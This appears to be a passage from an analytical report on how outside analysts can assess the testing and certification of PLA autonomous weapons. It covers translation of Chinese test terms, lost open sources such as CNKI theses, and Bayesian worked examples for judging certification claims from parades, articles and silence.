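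DOT&E has also become more secretive. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the office put its annual reports, including old ones, behind a login that requires a Defense Department card. An official said adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. Chinese officials could give the same reason for their own silence.

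Responsibility for testing American autonomous systems may move too. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth started work toward a separate command for autonomous warfare. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* names a joint task force as the body to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. If the plan turns out that way, the same organization could both test and use an autonomous system. Each Chinese service already seems to oversee tests of its own weapons, as Curriden noted.

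American teams don't always follow their guidelines. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (October 2026) covered another GAO review, of 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on four projects said their requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and officials on three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The principles come from a 2021 memo and are not binding, and 10 projects are too few to give a reliable rate. Still, the answers show why it is unfair to compare the text of Directive 3000.09 with a Chinese engineer's complaints about his test range. A fair comparison would be between the two countries' rules or between their practices, and of the practices, only America's are even partly public.

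### Assuming that the PLA doesn't care

It is just as wrong to conclude from the PLA's lack of these institutions that it is indifferent to reliability. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, came close to drawing that conclusion in its final report in March 2021. It saw little evidence that America's competitors had equally rigorous procedures to ensure that autonomous weapons were responsibly designed and lawfully used. It also expected that any promise by Russia or China to ban such weapons would probably be empty.

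The commission's remark about procedures was defensible at the time, since China's current test and appraisal regulations came a year later. But China treats its test procedures as secret, so "little evidence" means less than it otherwise would.

Chinese military authors had already raised many of the commission's concerns. Metcalf cites specialists at the PLA's Academy of Military Science who asked in 2019 how anyone would assign blame if an intelligent weapon destroyed civilian targets by mistake. In 2020 two writers in PLA Daily warned that design flaws, program defects and operator errors could make smart weapons "short-circuit," and that responsibility would then be spread among designers, producers, managers and users. The articles Bresnick collected for his Roadblocks study contain similar doubts about whether the technology can be trusted.

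This evidence shows that some people in the PLA worry about reliability. The commission's statement about procedures could still be true, because officers can worry about a problem for years without having a good way to test for it.

American history is another reason not to assume that a military without an independent test office doesn't care whether its weapons work. According to Yang and colleagues, the US Army opened its Aberdeen Proving Ground in 1917, and the American military formally adopted operational testing in 1971 but had no independent test office until 1985. American commanders in 1975 cared whether their missiles worked, but the services largely evaluated their own weapons, which made it easier for a weak result to go unchallenged. The same could be true of the PLA.

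Beliefs about Chinese recklessness can affect American policy. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revision of American targeting doctrine approved in April 2026. The document isn't public, but according to Bloomberg, it warns that the speed of war and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems." If American planners think that the PLA fields such systems without testing them properly, which nobody has documented, they may feel pressure to shorten their own tests.

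### Borrowed words and formulas

Chinese writers on testing have read a lot of American material, as the many articles on foreign lessons show, so their texts can look familiar to American readers. Translation adds to the resemblance.

试验鉴定 is usually translated as "test and evaluation," which is also the Pentagon's term, but "evaluation" can understate what 鉴定 means. An American evaluation is advisory. DOT&E reports how a weapon performed, and other officials decide whether to field it. In the EDD's sequence, 鉴定 can be the decision itself, since the status appraisal (状态鉴定) settles the design. Translating 鉴定 as "certification" would overstate it, because the approval for fielding comes later and has a different name.

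The same Chinese word can also mean identifying or authenticating something. Yang and colleagues mostly write "T&E" in English, but near the end they refer to China's "test and identification work," which is almost certainly a translation of 试验鉴定. In an article about drones, a reader could mistake an "identification test" for a test of whether the drone recognizes its targets. The usual Chinese word for recognizing targets is 识别.

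According to the same article, the "equipment development department" and the production department take part in both performance and operational tests. This is a conflict of interest if the first term means the engineers who designed the weapon, but it may only be official supervision if the term means the EDD. The mention of the production department makes the first reading more likely. The Chinese original would probably settle the question, because the EDD's name uses 发展 for "development", while engineers usually call the development of a weapon 研制.

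The word 可信 is also easy to misread. It means that something can be believed or trusted, but its technical sense depends on the field. In computer security, 可信计算 is "trusted computing," which protects hardware and software against tampering. In simulation, 可信度 is a model's credibility, or how well it matches reality. In writing on AI, 可信 usually becomes "trustworthy," which may cover explainability and fairness as well. Engineers use a different word, 可靠, for equipment that seldom breaks down. If a PLA unit advertised for a 可信 control module for a drone, an English summary that called it "trustworthy autonomy" would suggest that the unit had adopted something like the Pentagon's principles, when the unit might only want a chip that an enemy can't alter.

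Borrowed mathematics can mislead in the same way. Yang and colleagues present a formula for a weapon's effectiveness that they trace to American work of the 1970s:

*E* = *A* × *D* × *C*

*A* gives the probabilities that the weapon is in each possible state, such as working or broken, when the mission starts. *D* gives the probabilities that it moves from one state to another during the mission. *C* measures how well it does its task in each state. A drone that works at the start of 90 percent of missions and keeps working through 80 percent of those is in working order throughout 72 percent of all missions. If *C* is the chance that a working drone hits the right target, and that chance is 70 percent, the drone's effectiveness is 0.72 × 0.70, or about 0.50. If *C* is instead the chance that a working drone obeys an order to turn back, and that chance is 95 percent, its effectiveness is about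 0.68.

American and Chinese testers could apply the same formula to the same drone and get different answers because they were measuring different things. A Chinese paper that uses the formula shows that its authors know the method. To learn what they value, a reader would need to check what they put into *C* and what result they would accept as a pass.

### Obedience, accuracy and the law

Metcalf offers a theory of what the PLA would want to measure. The PLA belongs to the Communist Party, and PLA writings treat military ethics as a political matter in which good conduct follows from the Party's guidance. An operator who launches an autonomous weapon hands control to software at some point, and Metcalf says current PLA doctrine does not accept this. He therefore thinks the PLA's main problem is how to benefit from autonomy while giving the Party the absolute control it demands. On this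 view, tests would have to show above all that a weapon stays under command.

The theory fits the PLA's structure, but Metcalf's own sources give it little direct support. None of their authors discussed the Party when writing about the ethics of military AI. Metcalf suggests that they may have taken its role for granted. That is possible, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because the theory would fit whether or not they used political language. These authors also had other reasons for wanting human control. Hong, a PLA Daily columnist, argued in 2021 that humans must keep the "right to fire," basing this on the law of war and the civilians killed by American drones.

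Statements about keeping humans in charge can't separate these motives, since every military wants its weapons to obey. The choices that testers and buyers make are more revealing:

| Choice | If obedience matters most | If accuracy matters most | If legal compliance matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the drone does when it loses its radio link | Holds fire or returns, even with the target in view | Attacks if it is sure enough of the target | Attacks only within limits set by an earlier legal assessment |
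| The main pass mark | How often it obeys a recall order, including under jamming | How often it hits the right target | How often it spares civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers |
| Retraining by units | Only a high authority may allow it | Allowed if test scores improve | Allowed after a new legal review |
| Who can block approval | Commanders and political officers | Engineers and test staff | Military lawyers |

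These priorities overlap, because a drone that bombs the wrong truck is both inaccurate and disobedient, and may have broken the law. The best evidence of which one the PLA ranks higher would come from a case where it had to sacrifice one for another. Suppose one version of a drone's software hits the right target on 92 percent of flights but fails to follow 3 percent of recall orders, while another hits the right target on 84 percent and follows almost every recall order. If testers passed the second and rejected the first, they would be putting obedience ahead of accuracy.

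Even that wouldn't prove that the Party was the reason, since an American commander might choose the same version. Evidence for Metcalf's theory would have to be more specific, such as a safeguard against the PLA's own officers. Ordinary military caution would not easily explain a drone that a political officer must help to unlock, or one that headquarters in Beijing can disable over a local commander's objection. No public source appears to show a requirement like this for a conventional autonomous weapon.

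The public evidence is mixed. NUDT insisted on a remote emergency stop for its counter-drone vehicle, which is consistent with a concern for control but also with ordinary workshop safety. By contrast, engineers on state television promoted their swarm's independence, saying it could finish its mission with no signal. The EDD's published definition of fielding approval does not mention obedience, but it has to cover rifles and trucks as well as drones.

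Metcalf also predicted that the PLA would use AI to improve existing capabilities in the near term and would not adopt fully autonomous systems until it had solved the problem of control. If the self-targeting mine shown at the September 2025 parade is in service, the PLA accepts a good deal of autonomy in at least one kind of weapon. But the mine is a weak test of his prediction, because it waits in an area that a commander has chosen, and navies have used simpler mines that detonate on their own for more than a century. His theory remains a plausible account of what Chinese leaders want, but no one has yet shown that these preferences affect how the PLA tests its systems.

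### When a comparison is justified

Chinese and American testing really are alike in some ways, partly because of mathematics and engineering. To be 95 percent confident that a drone fails on fewer than 1 percent of its flights, testers need about 300 flights in a row without a failure, because a drone that failed exactly 1 percent of the time would have only about a 5 percent chance of completing them all (0.99 to the power of 300). The calculation is the same in both countries, and so is the difficulty of covering every kind of weather, terrain and jamming in those flights. An analyst can safely assume that Chinese testers face this problem, but not that they fly 300 times or insist on 95 percent confidence.

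Borrowing from American methods likely explains another part of the resemblance. Yang and colleagues describe American planning documents that resemble the Chinese test master plan. They date the American interest in combat effectiveness and suitability, which Chinese operational tests also assess, to the reforms that followed the Vietnam War. Chinese specialists have studied these reforms closely.

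An analogy is justified when there is a specific reason for the two sides to be alike and evidence from the other side that could have shown it to be wrong. Thamm used one successfully. When a source saw a sphere being lowered into a Soviet ALFA submarine in 1981, Thamm recognized that it resembled a rescue sphere by a West German submarine designer. He didn't assume that the Soviets had one because the West Germans did. Engineers estimated from its size that it would hold 37 to 39 men, which agreed with reports of a small crew, and photographs showed a seam in the submarine's outer coating where the sphere could break away. If the sphere had been far too small for any plausible crew, or the coating had been unbroken, he would have had to reconsider the comparison.

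In *Simple Culture-Informed Models of the Adversary*, a RAND paper based on three decades of work on modeling adversaries, Davis (2016) recommends keeping more than one model of how an adversary thinks, because the best single estimate has often been wrong. For the PLA, an analyst might write down one model in which testers can stop a drone that fails and another in which they can only advise the air force. Both models predict journal articles that praise rigorous testing, so another one shouldn't change the analyst's mind. Only the second predicts that brigades will sometimes receive a drone with a fault that testers have already reported.

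Heuer's advice to look for the assumptions on which a judgment depends suggests a simpler check, which is to see whether a claim still has support without the American example. The EDD's own glossary supports the claim that a Chinese operational test should include an opponent. But the EDD's configuration standard has no rule that a drone must be retested after its software is retrained, so without the American example, the claim that the PLA does this, as any serious military would, is only a guess.

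## Drawing conclusions when records are missing

Even analysts who don't guess from American practice have to work from incomplete Chinese records. Some documents, such as test reports, were never public. Others were online a few years ago but no longer are. If a search in 2026 finds nothing about a drone's tests, the PLA may never have tested it, the PLA may have kept the tests secret, or a published document about them may have since disappeared.

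### Sources that outsiders have lost

The best-known restrictions affected China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the archive that Bresnick searched for his Roadblocks study, but they were narrower than they sound. In June 2022, China's internet regulator announced a security review of the company that runs CNKI. According to China Media Project, the regulator said the database held important data on national defense and other subjects. In spring 2023, the company told customers in its *Notice of Suspension of Partial Services* that it would cut off part of their access from April 1 to comply with rules on sending data abroad.

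The audit covered theses, conference proceedings, patents and statistics, according to *Select CNKI resources undergo temporary suspension*, a notice from the California Digital Library (CDL), which buys databases for the University of California. It didn't cover journals, but CDL's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024) says CNKI had separately taken down some journal articles while it checked their copyright. Victor reported that some journals related to national security stayed closed in 2024, so both kinds of gap may exist. A library's budget can also create gaps. The University of California subscribes to theses in only four of CNKI's ten subject series, which don't include electronics and information science.

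CNKI reopened the theses in stages. The March 2024 chart from its distributor, East View's *Chinese Regulatory Actions Impact Map* (2024), lists theses on literature, education and economics as available for testing. Theses in the series for politics, military affairs and law, and in the one for electronics, were still closed. By April all the theses were back, but East View still listed the patent collection as completely suspended, without even abstracts. That suspension was mostly an inconvenience, because researchers can find published Chinese patents elsewhere. Losing the theses for a year was more serious for anyone studying how systems are tested, since a thesis has room for methods and failed trials that a journal article leaves out.

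American research may have helped cause the restrictions. CSET's *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Beijing acted partly because studies by US think tanks had alarmed it. The newspaper mentioned CSET because it used CNKI and other open sources. Brussee and von Carnap (2024), in *The Increasing Challenge of Obtaining Information from Xi's China*, also name geopolitical tension as a main reason data about China are disappearing. If these accounts are right, Beijing is most likely to close the sources that outsiders learn the most from.

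The Chinese authorities later restricted what people inside the country may post online about the military. Ten government and military bodies issued the rules on February 8, 2025, and they took effect on March 1. Jiang (2025) reports in *Rules on dissemination of military info unveiled*, an article in the state-run China Daily, that the rules prohibit posting unpublished information about how weapons are developed, produced, tested and deployed, and about their technical performance. The rules also encourage posts about achievements in military modernization. Someone who posts a video of a drone crashing at a test range therefore risks punishment, while a post celebrating the drone's official debut is welcome. If people obey the rules, the public record will make Chinese drones look more reliable than they are, even if nobody lies.

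China Media Project notes that the rules cover anyone in China who spreads military information online and require operators of military-themed accounts to verify their identity. On August 14, 2025, the regulator published a set of cases against accounts that had broken the rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China investigation into illegal and irregular military-related self-media accounts* (2025). These accounts matter because Chinese military enthusiasts often show new equipment before officials do.

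The authorities' reasons for acting when they did are unclear. Hope (2025), in *Military Content Restrictions Could Indicate Trouble Ahead*, points to leaks and to a December 2024 warning from the Ministry of State Security that foreign spies were mining open sources. The ministry had complained that some official units were not properly checking what they released. Hope also says the rules may have preceded a military operation or another purge, as earlier restrictions had, but that this can't be determined for now.

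Other sources became unavailable earlier, though the dates are less clear. Morris writes that the PLA withdrew access to its air force and navy newspapers several years ago, and that *China Military Science*, one of its most authoritative journals, appears to have stopped being available to the public. The newspapers may be the greater loss for anyone studying certification because they covered the individual services in detail. A report identifying a regiment and the drone it was assessing would be more likely to appear in them than in a national newspaper.

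The US government, not China, ended most public access to its translations of foreign media. During the Cold War, the CIA's Foreign Broadcast Information Service translated foreign newspapers, broadcasts and speeches, and libraries could buy the translations. In 2013 the CIA closed World News Connection, which carried the translations to universities. In 2016 it absorbed the translating organization, by then renamed the Open Source Enterprise, into one of its directorates, and people outside the government lost most of their remaining access. Morris wants the Library of Congress to revive the service.

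Machine translation now does much of that work, as it did in CSET's procurement studies. But software can translate only what somebody has collected, and Morris points out that commercial providers have little reason to collect obscure PLA journals or provincial defense publications. The old translations also preserved dated copies, so a researcher who has a 2009 translation of an article in the navy's newspaper can still cite it after the newspaper has gone offline.

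### Checking a study whose sources are gone

CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* is based on procurement requests that are no longer accessible online. Probasco and colleagues quote from individual requests but don't cite them, both for this reason and because the requests are sensitive. They invite readers with questions to contact them. They don't say when the requests became inaccessible, or whether officials removed them, the websites routinely deleted old notices, or foreign users lost access. China Observers, a European network of China specialists, lists broken links, registration barriers and blocks on foreign users among the obstacles researchers meet on Chinese websites, including procurement platforms.

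One example is the request for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once. A reader might want to know whether the buyer was an official test institution or a university, whether the Chinese text required the system to fly the aircraft or only simulate them, and whether the buyer later canceled the request. Anyone with the original could quickly answer the first two questions. Without it, the reader has to trust the researchers' translation and judgment, or ask them for the document, which they may not be able to share.

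Repeating the study with new requests would not adequately check its findings. Suppose another team collects requests from 2025 and 2026 and finds half as many about drone swarms. The PLA might have lost interest in swarms, met its needs or moved such purchases to closed channels, or the first team might have counted too generously. The second team could rule out that last explanation only by applying its own method to the first team's documents.

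The researchers could make such work easier to check without publishing sensitive files. They could deposit copies with a library that admits approved scholars, or publish a list of each request's date, type of buyer and subject. They could also publish a digital fingerprint of each saved file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Someone who obtained a copy years later could use it to confirm that the document was the same. Each option has drawbacks. For example, the Chinese authorities might learn from a detailed list which notices foreigners find most useful.

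Messingschlager (2026), in *Conditional Access and Epistemic Resilience in European China Studies*, proposes that scholars attach an "access-and-constraint statement" to their work, describing what they could and couldn't obtain. For a study of Chinese drone tests, this would include the date of each search, the databases and subject series the researchers could open, and how many articles they knew only from abstracts. A reader could then tell whether two studies disagreed about the PLA or had looked at different documents.

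Messingschlager uses a statistical term for this problem, saying the data are "missing not at random." If censors removed the tenth of all articles on drones that described failures, the rest would be misleading, and collecting more of them would not help. A library fire that destroyed a tenth of the articles would still leave a fair picture. Messingschlager cites evidence that only about 80 percent of links to Chinese policy documents still worked after two years, and that the government was more open about policies affecting citizens' daily lives than about national security. A dead link doesn't prove censorship, because officials also rebuild their websites. But weapons testing is a national security matter, so researchers should expect to lose more of those records.

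### What PLA authors leave out

Wang and colleagues at RAND reviewed more than 100 PLA-related articles from 2024 and 2025. They found little about the risk that AI would escalate a conflict, AI systems acting outside human control, or AI and the spread of weapons of mass destruction, though Western specialists often discuss all three. They found nothing that focused on making "politically reliable" AI, or AI that meets the Communist Party's political and ideological requirements. This surprised them because other Chinese government departments had issued several rules on AI-generated content during the same period, some of which penalize output that defames the PLA.

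The RAND team says it can't determine why PLA researchers neglect these subjects, and it doesn't conclude that the PLA is unworried about losing control of its weapons and so doesn't test for it. The team suggests four possible reasons for the gaps on escalation and control, and a separate one for the gap on political reliability. The table adds a sixth explanation, that the articles exist but the search missed them.

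| Explanation | Why the search would find little | Evidence that would favor it |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of interest | Authors think other problems matter more | Internal journals and course lists also omit the subject |
| Unrecognized risk | Authors have not thought much about it | PLA experts treat the subject as new when foreigners raise it in talks |
| Secrecy | Authors write about it only in restricted journals | A public article cites an internal study |
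| Division of labor | Civilian experts handle it | PLA officers help to draft civilian guidance on AI safety |
| Default assumption (political reliability only) | Designers take it for granted | A routine contract or standard includes it as a basic requirement |
| Incomplete search | The articles appeared elsewhere | A search of strategy journals finds them |

The RAND data can't show which of these explanations is true because each would produce the same result, a set of articles that hardly mention the subject. A thousand more articles from the same journals would not help. An analyst needs evidence that would differ depending on which explanation was true, and nearly all of the evidence in the right-hand column lies outside the journals the team read.

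It is quite plausible that the search missed discussions of escalation. The 16 journals on the RAND list have titles such as *Modern Defense Technology*, *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Control Theory and Applications*. An engineer writing for them about radar has no particular reason to discuss how a war might spread. *China Military Science*, a more natural place for that discussion, isn't on the list. Bresnick's earlier search used "deterrence" and "strategic stability" as keywords, so repeating it for 2024 and 2025 would be an easy way to see whether Chinese authors were discussing these risks elsewhere.

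The silence is also only partial. The RAND team quotes a 2024 article in which Shi Haiming of NUDT and his co-authors warn that autonomous weapons would make a "hegemonic" country readier to intervene abroad. They evidently meant the United States, but the concern is close to escalation. Metcalf argues that PLA authors sometimes raise awkward subjects by discussing foreigners. If so, a reader who counts only articles about China's own weapons will miss some relevant ones. A reader could also count PLA Daily's many statements that a human commander must decide as writing about uncontrolled AI, or treat them as a different subject.

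The same caution applies to the absence of articles about failed tests. PLA authors publish worries about AI that makes things up or is fooled by an enemy's false signals, so they are free to discuss some faults in general terms. But those articles don't show how often they would be allowed to report that a particular Chinese drone had failed.

### Putting numbers on a certification claim

Analysts still have to make judgments from such evidence, and a rough calculation can show how much each piece should change their confidence in a claim. The example below tests the claim that a drone swarm has been certified, given that it has appeared at a parade, in a journal article and in a procurement notice. Every input is an assumption chosen to illustrate the method, because nobody has measured the real values.

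Suppose the analyst starts with a 20 percent chance that the swarm has been certified. That is one chance for and four against, or odds of 0.25. Each new piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often it would turn up if the claim were true than if it were false. If 30 percent of certified swarms appear in parades and 20 percent of uncertified ones do too, the ratio for a parade is 1.5. The analyst multiplies the odds by the ratio:

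*new odds* = *old odds* × *likelihood ratio*

and then converts the result back into a probability by dividing the odds by one plus the odds.

The ratio for the parade is only 1.5 because the PLA has reasons to show unfinished weapons. The ratio for the article is 1.1, since engineers write about swarms at every stage of development, and the ratio for the notice is 1.2. Multiplying the prior odds by these ratios gives 0.25 × 1.5 × 1.1 × 1.2 = 0.495. The three pieces of evidence therefore raise the probability that the swarm is certified from 20 percent to about 33 percent, so it is still more likely than not to be uncertified.

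Even 33 percent is too high if the evidence overlaps. The article's description may come from television coverage of the parade, and the notice may come from a military school that wants a classroom model of the swarm it saw there. All three pieces of evidence would then trace back to one announcement, so the analyst should count only the parade, which lowers the odds to 0.375 and the probability to about 27 percent. News reports on the frigate Qinzhou's algorithm overlapped in much the same way.

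Suppose there is a credible report that a named brigade is carrying out an in-service assessment of the swarm. That step comes after approval for fielding, so its ratio should be much higher, say 6. The report isn't conclusive, because the reporter may have used the term loosely, or the brigade may have an early batch that the PLA issued before approval. Multiplying the odds of 0.495 by 6 gives odds of 2.97, or a probability of about 75 percent. If the three earlier items were really one, the result is about 69 percent, so how the analyst counted the weak evidence makes little difference once there is one good piece.

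The next table shows how the 75 percent changes when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Input | Low value → result | High value → result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability (20%) | 5% → 38% | 50% → 92% |
| In-service assessment (6) | 2 → 50% | 15 → 88% |
| Parade (1.5) | 1 → 66% | 3 → 86% |
| Procurement notice (1.2) | 1 → 71% | 2 → 83% |
| Journal article (1.1) | 1 → 73% | 1.5 → 80% |

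The low and high values are also assumptions, and different choices would change the spread. Over these ranges, the starting probability matters most. Two analysts who agreed about every piece of evidence could end up at 38 and 92 percent because one started out more skeptical. The quality of the in-service report matters second most, so an hour spent finding out who wrote it and which version of the swarm the brigade had would help more than ten more articles.

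Researchers could replace the 20 percent with a starting figure based on evidence. They could list every Chinese swarm shown publicly before 2022 and find out how many have since received approval. Establishing this for even half of the list would be enough. They would need to decide in advance how to treat a swarm whose software had changed since it was first shown, because approval of the old version might not cover the new one.

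### What hearing nothing is worth

The same method works for silence. Suppose the PLA publicly announces 5 percent of the swarms it certifies, and a false or mistaken announcement appears for 1 percent of those it hasn't certified. An analyst should then expect to hear nothing 95 percent of the time if a swarm has been certified and 99 percent of the time if it hasn't. Dividing 0.95 by 0.99 gives a ratio of about 0.96, which lowers the estimated probability of certification from 20 percent to about 19 percent.

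An announcement would be far more informative than silence. Its likelihood ratio of 5 would raise the estimated probability of certification from 20 percent to about 56 percent. Silence is weak evidence because the PLA rarely announces certifications. If it announced 90 percent of them, silence would lower the estimate to between 2 and 3 percent. An analyst who argues from silence therefore has to show first that the PLA would probably have announced a certification.

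The Chinese military's record suggests that official silence is weak evidence that something did not happen. In December 2024, people in two Chinese cities filmed what many took to be a new stealth fighter flying overhead in daylight. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #1* (2025) notes that the defense ministry did not formally acknowledge the aircraft and that images posted online were among the only sources of information about the flight. A researcher who relied on official statements would have had no sign that it took place. The 2025 rules may make such amateur footage rarer, which would make a lack of public records even weaker evidence.

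Further months of silence don't necessarily add evidence. An analyst might check the news every month for two years, find nothing, and apply the ratio of 0.96 each time, which would lower the estimate to about 8.5 percent. That would be right if the PLA decided afresh each month whether to announce the swarm. But if it has a standing policy of not announcing swarms, every month's silence has the same cause, and the analyst has counted the same evidence 24 times.

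A lack of reports about one type of weapon is more informative when the PLA publishes reports about similar types. Suppose a search of PLA Daily found reports of in-service assessment for 18 of 20 new artillery systems but for none of 10 drone swarms known to be in use. The PLA might be skipping the assessment for swarms, conducting it under another name, or treating swarms as more secret than artillery. An analyst still couldn't say which, but she would have a reason to investigate that she wouldn't have if the newspaper reported no assessments for either type.

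### Following ideas from journals to units

The RAND team proposes a study to improve some of these assumptions. Researchers would track PLA field tests, exercises and deployments and compare them with the journal literature to learn how often a published concept reaches operational use, and whether PLA research reliably predicts what the military will field.

Answering the second question takes more than a list of articles whose ideas were later fielded. If PLA engineers publish on almost every possible use of drones, nearly every drone that enters service will match an earlier article, so a match will be only weak evidence that the journals predict what gets fielded. Researchers would have to follow published ideas forward to see which reached units, and trace fielded systems back to see which had appeared in the journals. They would also need to decide beforehand what counts as reaching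 a unit, or they could end up counting a failed prediction as a success because of a single television clip.

The study would have to track visible abilities, such as dividing targets without an operator, because it could seldom follow a particular method. For example, Fei and colleagues, whose 2025 article the RAND team cites, describe an algorithm for dividing strike targets among the drones in a swarm. An outsider might one day see footage of a PLA swarm splitting up to attack several vehicles, but could not tell from it whether their algorithm, another one or a human operator had divided the targets.

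It would need several kinds of record:

- The full text of each article, with the authors' units and the date the journal received the manuscript.
- Procurement notices that identify the buyer, saved before they go offline.
- Exercise reports that give the unit, the date and the type of equipment.
- Photographs and satellite images that can confirm where the equipment is and how long it has been there.
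- Evidence that a unit uses the system regularly, such as repeated orders for batteries and parts.

The study would also have to allow for deployments that nobody outside the PLA can see. Suppose researchers followed 100 concepts and found 12 in operational use. They could estimate how many they had missed by testing their search on systems already known to be in service. If the search found only 40 percent of those, the true number would be closer to 30. That correction would be too small if the known systems were the ones the PLA was most willing to publicize.

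Even a complete version of the study would measure fielding rather than certification, because a concept can reach a brigade before anyone approves it. Connecting the two would require approval dates, which the PLA doesn't normally publish. The study could still give the ratios in the calculation above some basis in evidence by counting how often articles and notices precede deployment.

Another difficulty is that an idea published in 2025 may not reach a unit until the 2030s. Researchers could get an answer sooner by starting with articles on drone swarms from before 2020 and looking for the results now, since the outcomes of some of those programs are known. But the PLA's air force and navy newspapers were already closing to outsiders in the years they would search for evidence of fielding, so they would need to record which years of each source they could still read.
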